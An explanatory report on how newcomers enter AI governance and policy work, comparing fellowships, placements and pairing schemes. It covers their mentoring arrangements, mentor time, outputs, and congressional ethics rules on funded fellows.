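# Mentorship for AI governance and policy researchers

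## What AI governance work is and how newcomers enter it

AI governance covers the laws, standards, institutions and company practices that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence, along with the research and advice behind them. Many people call it "AI policy", and Brundage (2024), in *FAQs and General Advice on AI Policy Careers*, treated the two terms as synonyms and defined the subject as the theory and practice of authoritative decisions about AI, whether public or private actors make them. Examples include a company deciding how to test a model before release and a parliament passing a law.

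People do this work in government offices, AI companies, universities, advocacy groups and think tanks. There is no standard training for it. When Brundage managed a policy research team at OpenAI, his colleagues came from political science, law, computer science, economics and philosophy. He wrote at the time that no formal credential was enough to show that a candidate would add value. Newcomers usually enter through a short fellowship, a temporary post in a government office or an arrangement with someone who already does the work, and they learn much of the job from the people they meet there.

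### What people in the field do all day

Most of the work leads to a document or a meeting. Researchers write papers, reports and policy memos, which are short documents that describe a problem and recommend an option to a decision-maker. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation with offices in London and Washington, says its experienced researchers write memos, blog posts and academic papers and advise decision-makers directly. Some of this writing responds to a particular bill. For example, in July 2026 the Institute for Law and AI, a research group, published a commentary on the proposed Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the act the best federal framework so far for the safety of frontier AI (the most capable models), but still harmful on balance as drafted because it would override so many state laws.

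Documents written inside government can gain legal force. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, a guide from a careers-advice non-profit, describes two kinds of congressional staff. Personal staff work for one lawmaker and handle everything from constituents' problems to a portfolio of policy areas, while committee staff specialise and have a larger hand in writing bills. Once a bill becomes law, agency civil servants turn it into rules that companies have to follow. A US agency normally publishes a draft rule and invites comments, which think tanks, companies and universities submit in the hope of changing the wording. Standards set out an agreed way to test or measure something. One source is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that also evaluates frontier models for national security risks.

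Briefings take up much of the rest. Politicians don't have time to become experts on every issue, and as 80,000 Hours puts it, they rely heavily on people they trust to help them form a view. Much of this happens in informal conversation.

Brundage said an ordinary day at a company involved meetings about research and product releases, reading other teams' writing, drafting internal memos and commenting on colleagues' drafts. Before becoming a manager, Brundage had spent more time leading individual projects from start to finish, which typically took some months.

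### Research and practice

Policy research is working out what governments and companies should do, while policy practice is getting it done inside an institution. Brundage further divided practice into implementation (carrying out a decision) and engagement (dealing with the people it affects). For a newcomer, the division between research and practice matters more, because doing each well takes different skills.

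Export controls on computer chips involve both research and practice. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* says that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, began researching such controls in 2019, when few policymakers were thinking about AI. Its researchers later testified to Congress about how useful the controls might be. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, does the practical work of administering the controls.

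Other research questions include which tests a company should have to run before it releases a model, how to govern the computing power that training requires, and which proposals could attract enough political support to pass. Some researchers forecast how fast AI will improve, so that officials can prepare. Researchers can usually choose their topics more freely than people in practice can, and they publish under their own names. However, several experts warned 80,000 Hours that much AI governance research may turn out to be useless, and its effects are hard to judge. Even when a government adopts a policy, it is hard to know whether a given paper influenced the decision or whether the policy was a good one.

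Practitioners have less say over what they work on. Publishing is harder for them because their papers may look like their employer's official position. They also get little credit, since a speech or a bill carries a politician's name even though many unnamed staff members wrote parts of it. But they see decisions as they happen and can tell when one is coming, which helps them time their work. Brundage found many AI policy papers unhelpful because of their timing. Some came too early and were too abstract for any particular decision-maker to use, and others were specific enough but arrived after the decision.

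80,000 Hours argues that carrying out a policy is often a bigger bottleneck than thinking of one. It gives a cautionary example from outside AI, the US response to the opioid epidemic. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, with broad public support, but aimed them mainly at prescriptions. Deaths kept rising through 2022 because illegally made fentanyl was by then driving the increase. The case makes it plausible that demand for regulation is not enough to produce regulation that works. It does not show how often AI policy fails for lack of ideas or for lack of people to carry them out, and the claim remains the judgement of a careers adviser.

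A newcomer therefore has to acquire policy judgment and research taste. Policy judgment is the ability to tell which proposal, made to whom and when, could be adopted and would then work. Research taste means the intuitions that guide a researcher's choice of problems, methods and next steps. Both consist largely of tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully write down, so others learn it by doing and watching. Brundage made the same point about written career advice, including that essay, noting that a reader may know the tricks of the trade and still need years to learn when to apply or ignore them.

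Research and practice overlap. GovAI expects its researchers to engage with policymakers themselves, and people in Washington commonly move between think tanks, contractors and government during their careers.

### The three routes in

A research fellowship is a fixed-term post, often about three months long, in which a newcomer carries out a project under guidance at a think tank or research organisation. In GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, for example, fellows will spend January to April 2027 in London researching a topic of their choice. Fellows may produce a report, a journal article, an op-ed or a blog post. Some fellowship work is not research. In GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, fellows take on projects proposed by GovAI or partners such as the UK government's AI Security Institute.

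In a placement, the newcomer works for a fixed term in a legislative office, government agency or think tank, doing whatever work the office needs. An outside programme arranges the post and often pays for it. The Horizon Fellowship, for example, places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in such offices in Washington for up to two years (Binghamton University, *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, 2026). Placements are also more restricted. Most US federal jobs require citizenship and nearly all congressional jobs are partisan, whereas GovAI takes applications from anywhere in the world.

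A pairing lets a researcher and a policy practitioner learn from each other while both keep their jobs. In March 2026, 31 scientists spent a week shadowing British parliamentarians and civil servants, who were to visit the scientists' institutions later in the year, according to the Royal Society's *New MPs, civil servants and scientists swap roles* (2026). The Royal Society's scheme is meant to teach researchers how their findings can inform policy and policymakers how to draw on researchers for evidence, according to the University of Bath's *Applications are open for the Royal Society Pairing Scheme*. It covers all of science, not just AI.

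Some people enter by other routes, such as a degree, an election campaign or a direct hire. There are also part-time courses, such as GovAI's in Washington, which takes about five hours a week for twelve weeks but is for people who already work in government or at think tanks. The three routes matter most to people outside those institutions. Horizon and TechCongress, a non-profit that places technologists in the US Congress, do not require policy experience. Khan's *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* reports that many TechCongress fellows had not worked in government before.

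### Mentor, supervisor and host office

A mentor is an experienced person who helps a newcomer learn the work and build a career, and may or may not have authority over the newcomer's tasks. A supervisor assigns or approves the newcomer's work and judges it. A placed fellow works in a host office, whose staff direct the fellow's daily tasks.

Programmes do not use these words consistently. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society that runs the oldest of the large US placement programmes, gives every fellow a "host office mentor". According to AAAS's *Expectations of Host Office Mentors* (2026), this person tracks the fellow's assignments, oversees progress and gives feedback. That is mostly a supervisor's job, but the mentor also introduces the fellow to useful people and later serves as a reference, which is closer to mentoring.

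AAAS's *Expectations of STPF Staff* adds two more sources of help: the society's own staff, who advise fellows and sort out problems with the host office, and "auxiliary" mentors, whom fellows should find for themselves. A fellow in a Senate office might report to the staff member who assigns the work, call a programme manager if the placement goes wrong, and have coffee once a month with a former fellow who has no stake in the office or the programme.

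There are practical reasons to split the roles between different people. The host office needs its work done, and the outside programme, which may be paying the salary, usually cannot direct that work. Horizon, for example, leaves supervision entirely to the host. A fellow may also hesitate to tell the person who will write their reference that the job is a bad fit. Research fellowships are simpler because the host and the programme are often the same organisation. GovAI gives each fellow a supervisor for the project and a research manager who coaches them on the work and on what to do next. In a pairing, neither partner supervises the other, since each is a guest at the other's workplace.

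### How the routes developed

Placements are much older than AI governance. AAAS's *Program History* dates the first to 1973, when seven fellows went to work in congressional offices that faced increasingly technical legislation. The Royal Society's pairing scheme has run since 2001. TechCongress began placing technologists in 2015 and sent 15 more fellows to Congress in January 2026.

Programmes specific to AI came later. A group at Yale University founded GovAI in 2016, published its first research agenda in 2018 and became a non-profit in 2021. The Horizon Fellowship started in 2022 and grew out of its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot's experience of recruiting for CSET in 2019, when many applicants understood the technology but had never worked in policy. Zwetsloot said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that hiring them was risky, that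 it was often easier to teach policy people the basics of AI, and that the technical applicants had few programmes to go to instead. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, incubated the fellowship and gave almost $3 million for the 2022 class. The older programmes have since moved towards AI as well. AAAS added a legislative cohort in AI for 2026–27, according to Vanderbilt University's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025).

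Demand for such people is high at the end of 2026. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills before the US Congress on 4 December, one of them still a discussion draft. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and those regulators would need staff.

In April 2024, Brundage's impression was that AI policy had too many junior researchers in need of supervision for the jobs available, and too few senior researchers who could work independently and mentor others. Brundage knew of no careful data on this. If the impression was right and still holds, the time of experienced people limits how fast the field can grow, so it is important to know which uses of that time teach newcomers best.

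The evidence on that comes from many kinds of sources. Programme documents and handbooks show what organisers promise and who is responsible for whom. Theory, backed by some experiments, describes how people learn when feedback is slow and ambiguous. Interviews with policy staff, trials and case studies of pairings, and programmes' own figures on applicants and alumni come closer to measuring results. Arms control, biosecurity and technology policy are older fields that can be used for comparison. First-hand accounts, press investigations and funding records provide evidence about discretion and the politics of mentor networks. The main weakness throughout is that very few studies concern mentoring in AI policy itself, and most of what researchers have measured comes from science and technology policy at large.

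## Programme documents: how fellowships outside government guide newcomers

Organisations that run research fellowships describe them mostly in calls for applicants and in job adverts for programme staff. Readers can work out from these pages who is meant to guide a fellow, how often they should meet and what the fellow should have finished by the end. The pages are also advertising. If organisers promise weekly meetings, they probably planned them, but the promise isn't evidence that the meetings took place or that anyone learned from them. What organisers publish afterwards doesn't always help. In its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026), GovAI presents its Washington fellows' projects and thanks the supervisors, but doesn't say how often they met the fellows or what their advice changed.

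### Three months at GovAI

A fellow on GovAI's winter research track will work in London from 18 January to 9 April 2027 for a salary of £12,000. GovAI pairs each fellow with a supervisor from its own staff or its wider network. The fellow spends the first two weeks exploring the field and then deciding on a research proposal with the supervisor's input, while other staff advise on which project and which kind of output would be most valuable. That leaves about ten weeks for the project.

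The fellow also sees a research manager every week. GovAI's *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*, an advert from autumn 2026, gives the fullest description of this job. Each manager looks after 10 to 15 fellows in a cohort of about 40 to 50, and must make sure they set clear goals and deadlines and get help with their project and with finding their next job. The supervisor has the main responsibility for feedback on the work. GovAI prefers research managers with research experience but doesn't require it, so the manager may be more of a coach than a researcher. The manager comments on research plans, but a fellow who has picked a weak question probably depends on the supervisor to say so.

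It is less clear how often fellows and supervisors talk. GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2026*, the call for the previous winter's cohort, mentions weekly meetings with supervisors, but the current call gives no frequency.

Alongside the project, GovAI runs weekly seminars on the subject matter, question-and-answer sessions with experts, and workshops on particular skills. Fellows also present unfinished work to each other, so some of the feedback comes from other newcomers. By the end, each fellow should have a finished piece of writing.

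One example comes from *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, part of the staff and fellow biographies of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank with its own fellowship. Calvin Duff spent a decade in the British Foreign Office, including two years learning Cantonese and written Chinese, then used a winter fellowship at GovAI to study how Chinese online media discuss Western essays on transformative AI. A supervisor who didn't know Duff's background would have been unlikely to assign that topic, which is a good argument for letting fellows choose their own.

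GovAI also selects for some of what it hopes to teach. One of its four criteria is judgement, meaning the ability to prioritise between research directions and sense which are feasible. This is close to research taste, although GovAI will accept signs that an applicant could develop it. The programme admits only about one applicant in 200, so its fellows might have done good work under almost any supervisor. GovAI reports that around 90% of fellows are very likely to recommend the programme and consider it much more valuable for their careers than what they would otherwise have done. Fellows can only guess at that alternative, and their ratings cover the whole experience, including the salary and the company of other fellows, so the figure can't isolate the supervisor's contribution.

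The Washington version is smaller, with about 20 fellows, and less open to foreigners. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* offered $21,000 for three months, but only to people who already had the right to work in the United States.

### Who picks the project

In winter 2026 GovAI offered a single research fellowship in London, but by the summer the fellowship had two tracks. The research track is for people whose later jobs will mainly involve producing or using research and policy analysis. The applied track is for people heading into communications, events, operations, programme management or fundraising, and for researchers who want to move into that work. The word "applied" is a little misleading, because GovAI tells applicants who want to do policy-focused research, or explain research to policymakers, to choose the research track.

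Applied fellows also chose their own projects originally. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* gave each fellow a mentor, two weeks to explore possible projects and ten weeks to carry them out. GovAI was open to almost any project if the applicant could explain how it would prepare them for a career outside research. For winter and summer 2027, GovAI or a partner organisation pitches the projects instead. GovAI lists the AI Security Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, among the partners from summer 2026. Past projects include a training programme for policymakers, a series of memos on live policy questions and software to automate an organisation's internal work.

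Partners were already submitting projects in summer 2026, although GovAI's call at the time still promised fellows a free choice, and the autumn job advert still describes both tracks as working on projects of the fellow's choice. GovAI may have changed its practice before updating the wording, or fellows may choose among the partners' proposals. GovAI also removed the sentence about a mentor and two exploratory weeks from the applied track's description. Applied fellows may still have mentors, since the job advert promises every fellow a supervisor.

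When a partner pitches the project, the fellow mainly loses practice in deciding what is worth doing. Fellows who choose their own project have to defend the choice to a mentor and work on it for ten weeks. A fellow on a partner's project instead gets to work for an organisation that wants the result and can tell whether it is any good, while one who designs an event series alone may never find out whether anyone needed it. This trade-off looks reasonable for people going into operations or communications, where employers usually set the task anyway. It would suit people learning to do policy research less well, and GovAI has left the choice with fellows on that track.

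The fellowship at IAPS, a think tank, also lasts three months and has a research track and an applied track, but it now gives fellows on both tracks less freedom. According to *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, IAPS typically places fellows within their supervisor's existing work and accepts only a few independent proposals in each cohort. Research fellows narrow down a question with their supervisor in the first weeks, then lead the analysis and writing. Applied fellows have run policy workshops, helped to assess grant applications and worked on memos. Yvette Bourcicot, formerly a senior civilian official in the US Army's leadership, worked with The Future Society, a non-profit, on implementing state AI safety laws.

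It is unclear whether this is a change, because two notices for the summer 2026 cohort described the fellowship differently. Effective Altruism New Zealand's *AI Policy Fellowship* offered "an independent AI policy project", whereas the notice at Rutgers University invited people to collaborate on an expert's "portfolio of work". Working inside a supervisor's project is attractive for someone who needs tacit knowledge, because the fellow can watch an experienced person decide what to do next on a problem they both know well. But the fellow also learns that one person's habits, good and bad, and a poor match would be a serious problem. IAPS asks fellows for their preferences and gives mentors the final say.

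MATS, a research fellowship based mainly in Berkeley and London, lets individual mentors decide how much say fellows have in choosing their research question. It began in late 2021 and covers technical AI safety as well as governance. Applicants to its policy and governance track apply to "streams", each led by one or more mentors with their own agenda, and MATS matches applicants with mentors by having them rank each other. In one stream, the mentors suggest three projects, ask applicants to refine one or propose another, and must approve the choice. Another mentor may assign a project. Two fellows on the same track can therefore get quite different training in choosing a question.

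Applicants to the *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship* at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science policy organisation in Washington, need an idea before they start. FAS looks for a concrete proposal with a credible route to adoption, and its staff then help the fellow pursue it.

### How much time a mentor gives

MATS gives the most precise figures. According to its *Autumn 2026*, fellows should expect to meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and exchange messages more often. MATS's *McKenna Fitzgerald*, which describes a policy stream led by a specialist at the research organisation RAND, gives one to two hours of one-to-one meetings a week. Over the ten weeks of the autumn 2026 programme, that is 10 to 20 hours out of about 400 hours of work. In another policy stream, two mentors each meet the fellow for half an hour a week, and the fellow must bring something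 for them to comment on. That requirement may matter more than an extra half-hour of meetings, because a mentor can correct a draft more usefully than a progress report.

Fellows at MATS also have a research manager, who helps with stalled projects, research plans and career questions. They submit a research plan about halfway through and present their results at a closing symposium. IAPS fellows have one weekly meeting with their mentor and another with a coordinator, who coaches them on career development, project management and productivity. GovAI, IAPS and MATS therefore all divide the work between an expert who judges the content and a staff member who keeps the project moving. If experienced people are as scarce as Brundage thought in 2024, this is a sensible way to use them, because they do not have to spend their time helping fellows plan their week.

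Fellows often stay beyond the initial three months, so comparing programmes by their advertised length underestimates how much guidance many fellows get. MATS offers extensions of 6 to 12 months, and about 75% of fellows take one, according to *Applying to MATS*, a post from January 2026. These extensions account for roughly 60% of the total time fellows spend in the programme. More than half of the last IAPS cohort stayed on for another 4 to 12 weeks.

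The MATS extension also gives mentors some power, because their endorsement counts towards the decision, along with a blind review of the fellow's milestones. A MATS mentor is therefore partly a supervisor, and a fellow who wants another year of funding has a reason to hide doubts about the project from the mentor. The research manager is an obvious person to tell instead, although *Applying to MATS* does not promise confidentiality.

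Part-time programmes offer much less contact. FAS expects fellows to work about five hours a week from 30 September 2026 to 28 February 2027. Each fellow has a monthly check-in with a staff mentor, plus further meetings if needed, and joins a group check-in twice a month. The monthly check-ins add up to about five scheduled one-to-one conversations over the fellowship. That may be enough for someone who arrives with a good idea and needs introductions, but it leaves little time to teach someone how to find one.

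### What fellows produce and for whom

MATS wants policy fellows to finish with something concrete, such as a memo, a comment on a draft regulation, a technical specification or a peer-reviewed paper. It names the intended readers as staff at government AI safety and security institutes, governance teams at AI companies, regulators, standards bodies and other researchers. Naming a reader makes a fellow think about what that person can decide. For example, a regulator can use a comment on a rule only while the rule is open for comment.

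Fitzgerald's stream tries to address Brundage's complaint about papers that arrive too late. Fitzgerald expects that an AI incident could create demand for legislation within weeks, when nobody has time to draft it. Fellows work out in advance what might trigger such a moment and what the politics would look like, then outline possible responses and the legal authority each would need. Earlier fellows prepared for biological attacks that use AI and for unemployment caused by AI. The risk is that this work will be too abstract, which is Brundage's other complaint about early work. Tying each proposal to a particular trigger should help, but it will be hard to know whether it does until one of the triggers happens.

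FAS fellows publish a policy memo together with a strategy for reaching the people who would have to carry it out. FAS trains them to spot opportunities, build coalitions and approach decision-makers. It also edits their writing and introduces them to people who matter for the proposal. The programme included a retreat in California in November and ends with an event in Washington in the week of 22 February, where fellows present their memos to policymakers. The most specific and actionable memo and advocacy plan may earn an extra $1,000. Of these research programmes, this one comes closest to teaching policy judgment openly, since fellows have to say who could adopt their idea and then go and talk to those people.

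However, five months is a very short time for that aim. Few policies go from memo to adoption that quickly, and at 20 hours a month, a fellow has about 100 hours in total, including the compulsory sessions. The Federation of American Scientists introduced its current cohort on 26 October in *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026). The fellows' projects include better evaluation of AI models for government use and stronger biosecurity protections, and it is too early to say whether any will be adopted.

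Horizon, the non-profit that runs the placements described earlier, also offers the Career Accelerator, a nine-month remote programme designed to help people get AI policy jobs. The programme has no research product. According to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)*, each participant gets a mentor who is a Horizon fellow, a Horizon alum or another policy practitioner. Participants can also take four to six weeks of optional training, at up to about five hours a week. The rest of the programme usually takes less than two hours a week and includes help with CVs and writing samples, advice on security clearances and introductions to hiring managers. Participants can apply for up to $100,000 to cover, for example, an unpaid policy job or a move to Washington.

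A mentor there passes on knowledge of how people get hired. This is also tacit knowledge, and often the kind that outsiders lack most. But the mentor and participant have no shared piece of work for the mentor to criticise. The programme is one of several entry points. Harvard's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026), for instance, advertises a workshop whose past participants have joined the Accelerator, the Horizon Fellowship or the Conservative AI Policy Fellowship of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

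The Talos Fellowship in Brussels combines a course with a placement. Fellows take an eight-week online course with readings, guest speakers and a policy brief, and attend a week-long summit in the city. Some then work at a think tank or similar organisation for four to six months. *Applications for the EU Tech Policy Fellowship*, an older call under the programme's former name, set out much the same plan, with €2,000 a month during the placement. The host organisation does most of the close supervision. Talos Network, which runs the fellowship, moves people who fail to secure a placement to a training-only track, where they get the course and the summit but not the months of daily work beside experienced colleagues.

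Cost explains some of the difference. Sending a fellow to the summit costs about €1,000, and funding a six-month junior placement costs €20,000, according to *Support Talos AI Policy Placements*. Participants consistently rate the summit among the most valuable parts of the programme. This is encouraging if the ratings reflect its real value, since it costs far less than a placement, but participants may equally just enjoy a week of meeting people more than months of office work. In *My Experience as a Talos Fellow*, Mason-Williams particularly valued the other fellows and recalled debates about the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as soon as it came out.

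Talos has run the fellowship since 2022. When it planned to expand in 2026, it published *Request for Proposals Talos Network MEL Consultant*, which sought a consultant to help evaluate its impact so far and improve how it tracked that impact. The request is unusually frank for a programme document, and it suggests that a programme can run for several years with a detailed plan for how its teaching leads to careers before anyone properly checks the plan against results.

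### The programmes side by side

The table lists the arrangements the organisers advertised. The MATS pay figure comes from *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* and applies to that cohort. The summer 2027 MATS programme will last twelve weeks and pay $19,200.

| Programme | Length | Pay | Time with a mentor | Who picks the question | What fellows produce | Who reads or uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
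| GovAI research track, winter 2027 | 12 weeks, full-time | £12,000 | Supervisor's hours not stated; research manager weekly | Fellow, with supervisor's input | Report, paper, op-ed or blog post | People working on AI governance |
| GovAI applied track, winter 2027 | 12 weeks, full-time | £12,000 | Supervisor's hours not stated; research manager weekly | GovAI or a partner pitches projects | Events, memos, training, software | Mainly GovAI or the partner |
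| IAPS, spring 2027 | 12 weeks, usually full-time | $18,000, or $24,000 for senior fellows; $3,000 more in Washington or London | Weekly mentor meeting, plus weekly coaching | Usually set within the supervisor's work | Research, workshops or memos | Policy audience |
| MATS policy track, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks, full-time | $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | At least 1 hour a week; 1–2 hours in Fitzgerald's stream | Varies by mentor | Memos, regulatory comments, specifications, papers | Government institutes, AI companies, regulators, standards bodies |
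| FAS, 2026–27 | 5 months, about 5 hours a week | $5,000 | Monthly one-to-one; group meeting twice a month | Fellow | Memo and plan for adoption | Officials and others who could carry it out |
| Horizon's Career Accelerator, 2026–27 | 9 months, part-time | Grants of up to $100,000 on request | Dedicated mentor; hours not stated | No research question | Job applications | Hiring managers |
| Talos Network, 2026 | 8-week course and 1-week summit; 4–6 month placement for some | Paid placement | Not stated | Fellow, for the policy brief | Policy brief, then placement work | Host organisation, during a placement |

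Several programmes in the table share fellows and mentors. Duff went from GovAI to the 2026 IAPS cohort, and at least two others in that cohort had already been through MATS. Mauricio Baker, a researcher at RAND and Oxford, leads a MATS stream on checking compliance with AI agreements and is also a featured mentor for IAPS's 2026 fellows. When someone who has been through two programmes later gets a good job, both can count it as a success, and neither can easily tell which supervisor made the difference. If a new fellowship recruits mentors who already work for the others, it adds less teaching capacity than its number of places suggests.

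## Rules and handbooks: who supervises fellows placed in government offices

In a government placement, an outside programme selects fellows, trains them for some weeks, helps them find a host office and often pays them. The office then takes over supervision. A fellow's mentor may belong to the office, to the programme or to neither.

Handbooks and ethics rules set out these duties more precisely than calls for applicants do, and people can get into trouble for ignoring some of the duties. But these documents are poor evidence of what happens in an office. A watchdog group compared the Senate's disclosure files with lists of past fellows and found that most of the fellows had not filed all the required forms.

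### From selection to a desk

TechCongress fellows who start in January 2027 will spend three weeks in orientation, according to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*. They will learn how bills move through Congress, how committees divide subjects and how to write memos and oversight letters. They will also visit universities, civil society groups and technology companies to hear different views on the same policy problems. TechCongress reported that the 2026 class learned to plan a committee hearing and had sessions on the norms and hierarchies of congressional offices.

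Fellows spend the next three weeks looking for an office. TechCongress' *How to host a fellow* explains that its staff send the fellows' names and biographies to offices in both chambers, and that fellows can also approach offices themselves. Each office follows its own hiring process and can make an offer without telling TechCongress. All 95 fellows so far have found a placement, but someone who has never worked in government has less than a month to judge a future boss. TechCongress encourages fellows to ask in interviews about an office's priorities, politics and working style.

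From then until October, the fellow reports directly to a senior member of staff, such as the legislative director who runs a lawmaker's policy work or the staff director of a committee. TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship* describes duties similar to those of other staff, including writing legislation, preparing hearings and explaining technical issues to members. TechCongress pays the fellow $6,500 a month and doesn't require the supervisor to check in with it. Its staff advise fellows on finding their next job, and a career coach helps towards the end of the fellowship.

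Horizon does more of its training before fellows leave their previous jobs. According to Rutgers University, the 2027 class will have ten weeks of part-time remote training in the workings of the federal government, memo writing and policy analysis, ending with a weekend in Washington. In April and May, fellows decide which hosts to pursue, while Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and prepares them for interviews. When the placement begins, the host takes over and Horizon starts paying a salary. Junior fellows, who typically have less than three years' experience and no PhD, can go only to think tanks, according to the notice from Binghamton University, so they have no congressional or agency supervisor during the fellowship.

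In summer 2026 Horizon also recruited for the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places people in executive branch offices for a year of full-time work on AI security, according to fundsforNGOs' *Apply Now for AI Rapid Response Fellowship (US)* (2026). Unlike the regular fellowship, it is for people with relevant experience who can contribute from the first day, and Horizon wanted placements to begin as soon as possible. The call, which Opportunity Desk reposted, cited a shortage of government staff who understand AI and cybersecurity as the reason. If agencies need help immediately, it makes sense to recruit people who already have policy judgment, since their supervisors will have less to teach, but this does not increase the number of people with that experience.

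More than 30 scientific societies sponsor fellows through AAAS. A physics society might pay a physicist in a Senate office, for example, while AAAS provides training and the senator's staff give daily instructions. When something goes wrong, the fellow first has to work out which of the three to contact.

### What AAAS asks of the host

AAAS gives mentors in host offices more detailed instructions than the other programmes do. Before the fellow arrives, the mentor should arrange the funding, a desk, a computer and building passes, and start any background check. AAAS also asks mentors to circulate the fellow's biography and a description of the assignment, so colleagues know why the fellow is coming. A month before the fellow arrives, the mentor should call to suggest reading and explain any changes to the assignment or the staff.

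On arrival, the fellow should get an introduction to the office, an organisational chart and a schedule of meetings for the first month. The mentor must also explain the limits on speaking for the office. This is important for someone used to academia, where researchers normally speak for themselves. An outsider may take a fellow's remark at a conference for the agency's position, and the fellow may not yet know enough to realise this. Office norms on confidentiality also limit what the fellow can say.

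Within 45 days, the fellow must write a Fellowship Impact Plan, negotiate it with the mentor, and submit it. The plan sets out the year's projects and learning activities. Both of them can refer to it if the fellow ends up doing only routine work, although AAAS does not say what happens if the office ignores it. The 45-day deadline is probably about right, because a fellow who wrote the plan on the first day would be guessing at what the office needs.

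After that, the mentor should ideally meet the fellow for at least half an hour every other week. This comes to about 13 hours over twelve months, while a MATS fellow gets 10 to 20 hours with a mentor in ten weeks. The comparison is a little unfair to AAAS, because a placed fellow also sits near the mentor, attends the same meetings and gets comments on drafts. Fellows probably gain much of their tacit knowledge from this daily contact. But a mentor who is rarely at their desk could meet the AAAS standard and still teach very little.

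The mentor should also allow time for outside events and, at the end of the year, answer an online survey about the fellowship. AAAS staff also visit first-year fellows once a year, with the mentor if possible, and survey fellows on what they have learned. With one visit and some surveys, AAAS may notice a placement that has clearly failed, but it is less likely to notice a mediocre one, especially if the fellow still needs the mentor's reference.

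AAAS also has a pledge for fellows and mentors to discuss and, if they like, sign. The fellow accepts "primary responsibility" for completing the fellowship successfully, promises to arrange the meetings and acknowledges that mentors have full schedules. The mentor promises regular check-ins and a view of the office's wider work, and agrees to help find a replacement if they can no longer do the job. Both agree to regularly review the fellow's performance and the mentoring relationship. A fellow with concerns can go to the AAAS programme manager.

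AAAS adapted the pledge partly from agreements between academic scientists and their postdocs or graduate students. A professor's job includes training students, and a professor's reputation depends partly on how well those students do. A branch chief in an agency has no comparable stake in a fellow who leaves after a year. The pledge is meant to create, by agreement, an obligation that professors already have.

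### Why Congress can accept staff it does not pay

House rules generally prohibit members from accepting private money for official work. In 1977 a House committee decided that the prohibition also covered free labour, because a company could otherwise support a lawmaker by lending staff. It made an exception for fellowships that primarily benefit the fellow's education and give no undue advantage to special interests. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) still includes that exception.

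Teaching is therefore a condition of hosting a fellow, and an office that uses one purely as free labour is formally breaking the rules. Members may choose their fellows but can't raise money for programmes that place fellows in their own offices. In a letter to members that the manual reprints, the House Ethics Committee also prohibited fellows from using business cards that suggest the House employs them.

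The Senate applies a similar educational test. Under the Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Senate Ethics Manual* (2003), the supervising senator decides whether a fellowship meets it. This is a weak safeguard, because a senator who decides that the fellowship qualifies gains a free member of staff.

For Senate disclosure purposes, the supervisor of a fellow in a personal office is the senator, even if a legislative director gives the fellow daily instructions. On a committee, it is the chair, or the most senior minority member for minority staff. The supervisor must use the Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025) to report how much the fellow earns from outside the government and who pays it. The report is open to the public and is due soon after the fellow's first four weeks, then every quarter, and again when the fellowship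 ends. A fellow who will work full-time for more than 90 days must also agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct, according to a guide from the Senate Select Committee on Ethics (2021).

The House expects paid fellows to follow its code too, but the ethics committee concedes that it technically can't enforce House rules against people the House doesn't employ. The committee recommends that offices get fellows to agree to behave properly.

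### When a bill touches the funder's interests

Suppose a foundation that supports AI safety groups pays a non-profit to run a fellowship, and the non-profit places an engineer in a senator's office. Four months later, the senator has to take a position on a bill that would make companies test frontier models before release. Some of the foundation's other grantees have campaigned for the bill.

The engineer had obligations before the bill appeared. The Senate ethics committee considers every source of money behind a fellowship, not just the umbrella organisation, so the engineer and the office need to know about the foundation as well as the non-profit. The committee advises them to ask about possible conflicts before the fellow starts. TechCongress requires its fellows to sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest.

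When the bill arrives, the engineer should tell the legislative director before working on it. The senator makes the initial decision on whether the engineer can take part, and the office can ask the ethics committee for advice. If there is a conflict of interest, or would appear to be one, the engineer has to leave the bill to a colleague, including the drafting and briefings, and can't advise that colleague, even informally.

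The decision would be easy if an AI company paid the engineer, because a Senate fellow funded mainly by one company, individual or industry can't work on issues related to that funder's interests. In a similar example in the House manual, a pharmaceutical company's scientist may join the Science Committee for a year but can't work on legislation that would directly benefit the company.

A foundation is a harder case because it sells nothing and may gain no money from the bill. But the Senate manual lists foundations among the sponsors whose interests can force a fellow to step aside, and it says some fellows may be unable to work for certain committees at all. The cautious course is for the engineer to stay off the bill unless the ethics committee clears the work. That could be a loss for everyone, since the office probably took the engineer on for this kind of question. The public dispute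 over who pays for AI fellows is also partly about whether a funder's policy goals should count as an interest.

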